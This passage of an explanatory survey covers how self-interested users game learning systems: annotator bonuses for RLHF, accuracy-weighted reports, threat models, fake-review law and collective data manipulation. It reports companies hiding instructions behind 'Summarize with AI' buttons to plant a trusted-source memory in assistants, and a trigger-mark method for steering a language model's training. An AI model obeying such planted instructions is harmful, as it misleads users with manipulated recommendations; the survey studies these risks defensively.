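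*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) discusses both methods as ways to get truthful feedback for RLHF. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, rewarding an answer that helps a judge model predict other answers. It does not test how human annotators respond to such rewards.

### Bonuses for careful work

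*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment with 90 annotators recruited on the research platform Prolific. Annotators could earn a bonus by correctly answering every golden question, a question with a known answer placed among the ordinary tasks. Half the annotators got real preference questions as their golden questions, and half got a type called "instructed" questions. The real preference questions were better at identifying careful annotators. But because both groups could earn the bonus, the comparison does not show how much more careful the bonus made them.

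Many preference questions have no right answer to check against. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose showing annotators the same question twice and checking whether their answers match. Someone who clicks at random will repeat their choice only half the time. They also compare a single bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. In their model, quadrupling the number of checks cuts the company's loss from not seeing annotators' effort to about a quarter of its original size under rising pay, but only to slightly under half with a single bonus.

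Liu and colleagues used real preference data alongside this analysis, but they modeled low-quality work as random labels. An annotator who always chose the longer answer would be consistent and could pass the check without reading anything.

Payments can also encourage a different kind of gaming. Hao and Duan cite research that found many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lied on screening questions to get better-paid work.

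### Weights that follow a person's accuracy

Hao and Duan consider platforms that learn the truth after people have reported. Waze, for example, could ask drivers how likely a road is to be congested, then check their reports against delayed data from sensors in the road. It would use the reports to fine-tune a language model and give more weight to people whose past reports were accurate.

A badly designed weight can reward exaggeration. Suppose drivers report the probability of a jam, and the outcome is 1 for a jam and 0 for a clear road. A driver gets a weight of 1 if their report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A driver who believes there is a 60% chance of a jam expects a weight of 0.3 if they honestly report 0.6. If they report 0.8 instead, they get a weight of 1 whenever there is a jam, so they expect 0.6.

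Hao and Duan instead multiply the driver's weight after each report by

1 − α(report − outcome)²

where α controls how quickly errors reduce the weight. For the same driver, the average squared error is 0.24 if they report 0.6, 0.28 if they report 0.8, and 0.40 if they report 1. Honesty therefore preserves the most weight. If the platform checks several reports in a round, it averages their squared errors before updating the weight.

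Over T rounds with N people, the platform's average squared error is provably at most 3√(ln N / 2T) above that of the most accurate person. With five people, this limit is 0.12 after 500 rounds and 0.04 after 5,000. The median has no such guarantee, because it can keep following an inaccurate majority even if one person is always right. A common alternative gives people weight for agreeing with the most likely answer, inferred from everyone's reports, so they can gain weight by copying the majority.

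In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether radio channels were in use. They used data from about 500,000 real transmissions, and their rule beat the alternatives they tested, including the median. The test used radio sensors and modelled strategic behaviour, so it does not show how people would respond.

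The proof assumes that people want to keep a high weight. Timothy Connor, who reported false wrecks to Waze in Takoma Park, wanted a quieter street instead. The rule would have reduced his influence after each false report, but he would still have had a reason to send another. Someone could also report honestly for months and then use their high weight for one lie that mattered. Since errors only reduce weights, people with poor records could gain by opening new accounts unless newcomers started with a low weight.

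The method works for traffic because the platform eventually learns whether there was a jam. The platform cannot check a preference for a friendlier tone in the same way. Even for traffic, the later check may be wrong, but Hao and Duan prove that if it is wrong at most 5% of the time, a person's best report differs from their honest one by at most 0.05.

### Judging users by the answers they choose

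A chatbot company usually cannot ask users to answer the same question twice, and it may not know the right answers to their own questions. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing users two answers to compare, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than the weaker model's, while careless users should choose it about half the time. The company has to link each user's choices over time, but it does not need to know who the users are.

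The chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons on average, and a random clicker would choose it in 25. Chance typically moves these counts by only three or four, so 50 comparisons are usually enough to tell the two apart.

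Cai and Li prove that their estimate of how attentiveness varies among users approaches the truth as the numbers of users and comparisons grow. The main proof assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. They then simulated 400 users, each making 50 comparisons, and removed the 20% who seemed least attentive. In four tests, removing them raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. A reward model made the attentive users' choices, so the tests do not show how well the method would identify careless people.

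The two models must also differ in quality by the right amount. If they are equally good, attentive and careless users look the same, and filtering did not raise the win rate in that case. If one is much worse, careless users are easier to spot, but Cai and Li note that very poor answers can make the comparisons less useful for training.

A careful user with unusual tastes may also look careless. Someone who prefers short answers might often choose the weaker model because its answers are shorter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in real RLHF data, where inconsistent annotators tended to err in a particular direction. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm. Filtering can therefore change what the model learns to treat as harmful, as well as reduce noise.

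The method also would not reliably catch a user who lies about only one subject. Suppose a fully attentive user answers 45 of the 50 comparisons honestly and chooses the weaker model in the other five to promote a political view. They would still choose the stronger model about 33 times. If a fifth of users were clicking almost at random, a filter that removed the least attentive fifth would probably keep this user.

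## Threat models and defences for self-interested users

A threat model can account for what users want, unlike a filter for careless users. Security engineers write threat models for intruders, but the method also suits customers and workers who mean no harm, as long as the model covers their incentives as well as their abilities.

### A threat model for a delivery platform

For each group of users, the designer asks what they want, which signals they control, what it costs them to manipulate those signals, how many people share the incentive, and what a wrong decision would cost everyone else. Here are illustrative answers for an imaginary app that delivers restaurant meals:

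| | Customers | Couriers | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want | A refund for a meal that arrived | Better-paid offers | Faster collection and more orders |
| Control | Reports of missing food | Phone location, time online | "Meal ready" button, reviews they solicit |
| Cost | A few taps, some risk to the account | A spare phone, or a pact to log off | One tap, or a few dollars per fake review |
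| Shared by | All customers, but each acts alone | Most couriers waiting in one place | Most restaurants at busy times |
| Who else pays | The courier or restaurant blamed | Other couriers, and customers if prices rise | Couriers who wait unpaid, rival restaurants |

People with the same role can have opposite incentives. A customer who wants a refund makes the service look worse than it was, while one who gives five stars out of kindness makes it look better. They need separate entries in the threat model, because correcting for one would worsen the other's error.

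Which defence will work depends partly on how many people share an incentive. If one customer falsely reports a missing meal, the app can check the claim against what other customers say about the same courier. But if all the couriers outside a station log off together, the app can't detect it by comparing them with one another.

The last row can show when a remedy would hurt honest people. Suppose some restaurants press "meal ready" five minutes early so that a courier is waiting when the food comes out. The app could respond by sending every courier five minutes later. Couriers would stop losing time, but food would go cold at restaurants that report honestly.

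### What security threat models leave out

The usual categories in machine-learning security describe an attacker's technique and knowledge, but not their incentives. An Amazon driver who hangs a phone in a tree would be carrying out a black-box evasion attack, because the driver alters an input to a trained model while knowing little about it beyond its outputs. Amazon couldn't use that label to estimate how many other drivers want to do the same.

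Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that researchers need threat models that fit real deployments better. They note that one survey of poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model's training data, identified no real cases, and a survey of attacks on recommender systems documented none in practice. Robust models are also less accurate on honest inputs and can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary ones.

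They work out when that loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers manipulate 1% of its inputs, always successfully. Out of 10,000 decisions, the model makes 495 mistakes on the 9,900 honest inputs and 100 on the manipulated ones, or 595 in total. A robust model that is equally accurate on both kinds of input must be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

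The answer changes if manipulation is common or especially harmful. With 20% of inputs manipulated, the same formula gives an acceptable loss of 19 points for the robust model. With 1% manipulated but each resulting mistake ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss is almost 9 points. A threat model for self-interested users helps a designer estimate how common and how harmful manipulation will be, because it records how many people share an incentive and how much a wrong decision would harm others.

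Raff and colleagues recommend looking first for defences outside the model, such as cryptographic signatures that help protect training data against poisoning. That advice needs adapting for self-interested users, because they are often authorised to send the data. A signature can prove that a location came from a particular courier's phone, but not that the courier was carrying the phone.

### Six ways to change the incentive

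A self-interested person has a reason to game a system if

chance of success × gain > manipulation cost + chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a false report of a missing meal brings a $20 refund and works 90% of the time. It takes $1 worth of effort and carries a 2% risk of losing an account worth $200 to the customer. The expected gain is $18 and the expected cost is $5, so lying leaves the customer $13 ahead. Each defence below changes one part of that calculation (the numbers are invented):

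| Defence | Example | Expected profit from lying | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signal | A courier's photo cuts the chance of success to 30% | $1 | The courier may have a reason to fake the photo |
| Costlier manipulation | Claiming takes a phone call worth $8 of time | $6 | Honest customers have to call too |
| Check against later outcomes | Comparing claims over many orders raises the chance of being caught to 10% | −$3 | Someone who lies only once is hard to catch |
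| Larger penalty | Being caught costs $1,000 | −$3 | Some honest people will be punished by mistake |
| Smaller gain | The app automatically refunds only $5 | −$0.50 | Honest customers wait for the rest |
| Secrecy | Customers don't know which claims succeed, which cuts the chance of success to 60% | $7 | People share what they learn |

Mistaken punishment can be a serious problem even when a check is fairly accurate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are false, and a check flags 80% of the false claims and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 400 false claims and 190 honest ones, so almost a third of the flagged claims would be honest. A platform could use such a check to decide which claims a person should examine, but closing accounts automatically would be hard to justify.

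When a rule has a sharp cut-off, it helps to reduce what people gain from a small change in score. Suppose an app gives restaurants rated 4.8 or higher a prominent place, worth $100 to each of them, and fake reviews cost $2 for each hundredth of a star. A restaurant will pay to raise its rating by up to half a star, so every restaurant between 4.3 and 4.8 has a reason to cheat. If the app instead gives restaurants $1 more in benefits for each extra hundredth, no restaurant gains from cheating, because each faked hundredth costs $2 and earns only $1.

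But if the price of fake reviews falls to 50 cents per hundredth of a rating point, every restaurant below 5.0 gains by cheating under the gradual rule, including those already above 4.8, which had no reason to cheat under the cut-off. A gradual reward therefore works only while manipulation costs more than the extra benefit it brings.

### Whether to reveal the rule

Hiding a rule can cause new mistakes if people act on an old version of it. In the earlier loan example, applicants who score 600 or more will repay, and anyone can fake up to 50 points. Suppose last year's cut-off was 600 and the bank has secretly raised it to 650. Applicants between 600 and 649 believe they already qualify, so they leave their scores alone and the bank rejects them. If they had known the new cut-off, they could all have faked enough points to reach it.

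Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a similar problem in which an institution judges people one at a time and updates its rule as it learns. People cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. Keeping the rules secret can multiply the institution's worst-case number of mistakes, compared with publishing each one.

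How much secrecy increases the worst-case number of mistakes depends partly on how many kinds of applicant can make themselves look alike. When a rule is public, people who cannot meet it have no reason to change their features, so a rejected applicant's features are genuine. When the rule is secret, some people change their features and are rejected anyway. If ten kinds of applicant can end up looking alike, the institution cannot tell which kind it wrongly rejected, so it learns less from the mistake, and the worst-case number of mistakes can grow roughly tenfold.

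These results seem to conflict with the Kenyan phone experiment, in which disclosure made the rules less accurate. But Shao and colleagues assume that people know the institution's past rules, and the Kenyan participants did not know them. The theory also concerns worst cases and assumes that some fixed rule would make no mistakes. Secrecy may therefore help with a new rule but backfire once people rely on outdated versions of it.

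An institution can also disclose only part of a rule. It is sensible to start by disclosing requirements that people can meet only by really improving, such as paying off a debt, and keeping fraud checks secret for as long as possible. People wrongly flagged by a secret check still need a way to appeal.

### Brokers and AI tools

A threat model that assumes amateurs will work alone can quickly go out of date. Suppose it takes 100 hours to find a way around a platform's checks, and each user would gain $50 by using it. Few people would do that much work for $50. But a broker who sells the method to 1,000 customers has spent only six minutes per customer and can charge each a few dollars.

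Fake reviews already have such a market. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who use Facebook to offer free products or commissions in return for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps. Specialised websites also coordinate reviews by people or bots, and their operators have developed sophisticated ways to avoid detection. A restaurant owner can buy fake reviews without understanding any of these methods.

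Ready-made software has done much the same for manipulating AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may favour the company when the visitor asks for recommendations weeks later.

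Microsoft reviewed links in emails for 60 days and found about 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including website plugins, marketed as a way to get AI assistants to cite a site more often.

These cases show that businesses tried to manipulate assistants, but not how often they succeeded. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported in its assistant, Copilot. Still, anyone writing a threat model before these plugins existed would probably have assumed that a marketing department lacked the skill to do this.

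Platforms can keep their cost estimates current by checking what brokers charge. The $5 hotel reviews on Fiverr and the $14 promotion that Fudan researchers bought are direct evidence of what manipulation costs a buyer with no technical skill. If such prices fell sharply, platforms would have reason to recalculate which defences still work.

### Laws against fake reviews

The law adds a penalty that a platform cannot impose by itself. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans businesses from buying or selling fake reviews, among other practices. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that the rule also covers:

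- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection
- company-controlled sites that pose as independent review sites
- suppressing negative reviews through threats, or hiding them while claiming to show most or all reviews
- buying or selling fake followers, likes and similar signs of influence

The rule took effect on 21 October 2024, and courts can impose up to $53,088 per violation, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). If a fake review earns a business $50, a penalty of that size would make the review unprofitable even with a one in 1,000 chance of having to pay. But the penalty deters a business only if it can pay and expects the authorities to act.

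Enforcement began slowly, with the FTC sending warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. KJK reports that some of the letters concerned companies that had paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

In April 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements it claimed would make children taller. The agency alleged that TruHeight's employees had posed as customers to write several thousand five-star reviews, and that the company used bots to praise its products on social media. The settlement imposed a $4 million judgment but suspended part of it because TruHeight and its owners could not pay the full amount. The FTC has since made the order final.

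The Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service in May 2026. They allege that it advertised local repair businesses that did not exist, and that its owners, employees and their relatives wrote reviews for those businesses (Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*).

In November 2026, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to a much larger settlement of $100 million over FTC allegations that it had misled customers about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton. Shein did not admit liability, but the order prohibits it from suppressing negative reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*).

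American regulators have become more lenient towards companies that make AI writing tools. In 2024, the FTC banned a company called Rytr from offering a service that generated customer reviews. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The FTC lifted the ban in December 2025 in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, reasoning that the service had lawful uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit, and that the original complaint had not shown that anyone published a false review written with it. The decision leaves such tools available and relies on punishing the people who misuse them.

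In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. The Act also covers brokers who offer to arrange them and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Under earlier law, the authority obtained commitments from Google and Amazon in 2025 to do more against fake reviews. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that use fake reviews, which could drive away more customers than the reviews had attracted.

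European Union law has banned businesses from posting or commissioning fake reviews since May 2022, when changes made by Directive 2019/2161 took effect. A business may not say that its reviews come from real customers unless it has taken reasonable steps to check. National authorities enforce the rules, and for some cross-border violations the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries affected. In January 2022, the European Commission reported that authorities had checked 223 websites and could not confirm that 144 of them were doing enough to ensure reviews were genuine.

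### When users act together

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) defines algorithmic collective action as users coordinating changes to their own data to steer what a company's model learns. One person's data rarely affects a model trained on thousands of people, but a small group can have a large effect if all its members change their data in the same unusual way.

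Suppose freelancers want a platform's model to tag their résumés with a particular skill. They agree on a rare mark, such as an unusual dash, and add it to résumés that carry the desired tag. The model learns to associate the mark with the skill, so a freelancer can later add the mark to get the tag. If the group makes up a share α of the training data and the model fits that data perfectly, its success rate is at least

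1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α

Here ξ is the share of other people's résumés that have the mark, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how much more common another tag is than the desired one on similar résumés. If one résumé in 1,000 already has the mark and Δ is 1, a group that makes up 1% of the data will succeed at least 90% of the time. If one in 100 already has it, the same group's guaranteed success rate falls to almost zero.

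Hardt and colleagues tested this idea by altering real résumés from a freelancing platform and training a language model to identify ten computing skills. When they changed both the text and the skill tag, they could control the model by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés (less than 0.5%).

Freelancers often cannot change the tags a platform uses for training, so results from changing only the résumé text are more realistic for ordinary users, although no actual freelancers had to organise to produce them. This approach required changing about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired tag, or 1% to 5% of all the data, depending on the skill. The model then reliably included the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

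*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that a system that can resist individual manipulators may still be vulnerable to a group, and that larger platforms may be more vulnerable than smaller ones. One likely reason is that the same share of a larger platform contains more people, who can pool more data to plan their strategy. But they also have to find each other, and 1% of a platform with ten million users is 100,000 people.

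Real movements also tend to split into several groups, as Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, while most theory considers only one. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that participants' mistakes, especially in labels, weaken the effect. Organisers may therefore do better with a small group that follows instructions carefully than with a larger, less coordinated one.

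People may also prefer to let others do the work. Suppose joining costs $10, and people who don't join still get 60% of whatever the group gains for each member. Joining is worthwhile only if the group already gains more than $25 per member, because only then is the extra 40% worth more than $10. Hardt and colleagues use a model of this kind to show why a group may need outside support to get started but can sustain itself once it is large enough.

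### Gaming as a complaint about the rule

Users who game a system together may have a legitimate complaint. Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", because the conflict arises when a company's goals differ from those of the people it judges. Platform workers often face low pay and irregular hours, and have little power as individuals to change the algorithms that manage them. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions research on using collective strategies to raise ride-hailing prices and get more exposure for under-represented musicians.

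Some collective action does not require false data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes music listeners who coordinate playlist changes to influence a recommendation system. The method takes little technical skill, and the paper emphasises authentic participation rather than artificial attacks. A fan who moves a favourite song up a playlist is expressing a real preference, although the coordination may make the song look more popular than it is.

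A group might also try to make a model ignore information that it should not use. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal, and give a sensitive demographic characteristic as an example. If the characteristic is unrelated to the quality the model is supposed to measure, the group may make the model's decisions fairer for people outside the group.

But many forms of gaming harm other users. A freelancer who uses the secret dash may take a job from a better-qualified one who has never heard of it. When drivers log off together, passengers pay more. A resident's false report may send traffic past somebody else's house. The people left out may be those with the least time, money or information, who already bear a larger burden under many decision rules.

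An operator can test whether a rule is at fault by reviewing a sample of the people who gamed it. If most of them deserved the outcome they got, the rule is probably too strict or measures the wrong thing. The bank with the 650 cut-off would find that the applicants who faked their scores could all repay. If most did not deserve the outcome, the operator has a stronger reason to prevent the gaming, though the rule may still be unfair in other ways.

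Hidden gaming is also a poor way to complain, because it often works only as long as the operator doesn't notice. Drivers who hang their phones in trees may get more work, but Amazon doesn't learn what they think is wrong with its dispatch system. An open campaign, such as a data strike in which users publicly withhold their data, makes the demand clear and gives the system no false information about those who take part. It may still make the service worse for other people, and its organisers have the same difficulty persuading enough users to join.
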